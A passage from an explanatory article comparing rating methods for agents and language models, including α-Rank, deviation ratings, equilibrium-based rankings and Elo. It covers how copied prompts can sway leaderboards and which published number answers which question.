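or 1/m if d is zero. The constant α sets how strongly success influences copying. An agent's score is the fraction of time that the population spends using it in the long run.

Adding a copy of an agent can change α-Rank's scores, as Marris and colleagues point out. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each option scores one third. Suppose a second scissors is added. If α is large, a winning agent almost always takes over and a losing one almost never does, so the population moves from rock to paper, from paper to either scissors, and from there back to rock. Two agents can now displace paper, so the population leaves it twice as fast as before. Rock then scores 40% and the other three score 20% each, even though paper beats rock.

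A large α also removes most of the information in the margins, since a 51% win rate can count almost as much as 99%. But the method can handle games with more than two players and with different roles, where finding a Nash equilibrium may take too long. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied it to Go programs, simulated football and poker, among others.

### Deviation ratings

To protect against copies in games with any number of players, Marris and colleagues use a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator randomly draws a combination of choices, one for each player. No player can gain on average by ignoring the coordinator and always making the same choice.

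An agent's deviation rating is the average gain, usually negative, that a player would get by always choosing that agent. Many equilibria may exist, so the method selects among them step by step:

1. Find the distribution of choices that makes the largest gain as small as possible.
2. Fix the gains that can't go any lower.
3. Make the largest remaining gain as small as possible without changing the fixed ones, and repeat until every agent has a rating.

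A copy adds a condition identical to an existing one, so it can't change any rating. In the example with A, B and C where Nash averaging fails, C still gets −2 with or without a second B. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two methods' ratings otherwise differ only by a constant.

For language models, Marris and colleagues set up a three-player game in which two players choose models, m_A and m_B, and the third chooses a task, t. If T(m, t) is the score of model m on task t, the first player receives T(m_A, t) − T(m_B, t), the second receives the negative of that, and the task player receives its absolute value. The task player therefore benefits from choosing tasks that separate the models. In the two-player version, it would benefit from choosing the hardest tasks, including ones that every model fails.

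One comparison of rating methods used August 2024 scores on the 18 tasks of LiveBench, a language-model benchmark. Elo and plain averages gave nearly identical ratings. Under deviation ratings, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first. Each was strong on a different task, such as code generation for Claude and summarizing for Gemini.

The tie is informative if users can pick a model for each task, but it also means that a model can place first by excelling at one narrow task. Noise probably makes this worse, because a method that searches for tasks with large gaps between top models will tend to find tasks where luck has widened the gap.

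### Redundant prompts and Elo

Liu and colleagues tested whether redundant prompts can change a ranking. They used 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and answers from 17 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. In their game, one player chooses a prompt that separates the models, a "king" chooses a model, and a "rebel" chooses a model to challenge it. The rebel gets the worst possible payoff for choosing the same model as the king.

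Researchers computed both a Nash equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium. To choose among several equilibria, they replaced ordinary entropy with a version that counts identical choices as one, because with ordinary entropy, adding copies could change the rankings. With the original prompts, the Nash and Elo rankings were similar, and only a few models moved by one or two places. The coarse correlated equilibrium put Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo in a tie for first.

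Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen sharply, but both equilibrium methods still ranked it first after 500. This is strong evidence that the equilibrium methods resist copied prompts, but not that Gemini was the best model, since Gemini was also the judge. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although the rankings changed gradually when the added prompts were merely similar.

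The choice of score can also affect which agents developers build. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, developers repeatedly added whichever new model scored highest. The models came to specialise in the skills most common among the prompts when Elo was used, but kept improving across different skills when the equilibrium ratings were used. Real developers have goals besides a leaderboard score, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

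### Which number answers which question

An agent's worst case is the lowest win rate in its row of the matrix, which its equilibrium score does not show. In the example with two scissors, all four agents have the best possible Nash average, yet each loses 80% of its games against some opponent. The equilibrium mixture does protect against the worst case, but a player gets that protection only by choosing among the agents at random with the right weights.

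| What to publish | Question it answers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate, or a rating with its pool and schedule | How strong is the agent on average against this pool? | Changes when the pool or, for ratings, the schedule changes |
| Nash average or deviation rating | How does the agent do when opponents or tasks are chosen strategically? | Many ties, and sometimes depends on very few results |
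| Lowest win rate in the agent's row | How badly can the agent do against one opponent? | Noise makes the lowest measured rate look too low |
| α-Rank | How often would a population use the agent if players copied success? | Copies change it, and margins count for little |
| Full win-rate matrix | Who will win the next match? | Needs many games for every pair |

The full matrix is the most complete option, and all the other numbers can be computed from it if it includes the number of games per pair. But a matrix for 100 agents needs 4,950 entries, and an entry based on few games can predict less accurately than a rating. In the Arena votes that Xing analysed, ratings miss a pair's win rate by only about 2 percentage points, so the matrix would need more than 600 votes per pair to predict better. In the three-agent table, where Elo misses by 17 points, ten games per pair would be enough. Multidimensional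 Elo is a compromise when there are too few games for the matrix and the cycles are too strong for one rating.

Publishing the underlying results also lets others check how much a ranking depends on a few of them. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that changing a deliberately chosen set of less than 1% of the comparisons could put a different model first. Their data came from Chatbot Arena and six other sources.

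A rating is still a sensible choice for a leaderboard with room for only one number per agent, as long as the cyclic share is printed above the table. Readers also need to know what share noise alone would produce, how large the cyclic component is, which agents were included, and how often each pair played.
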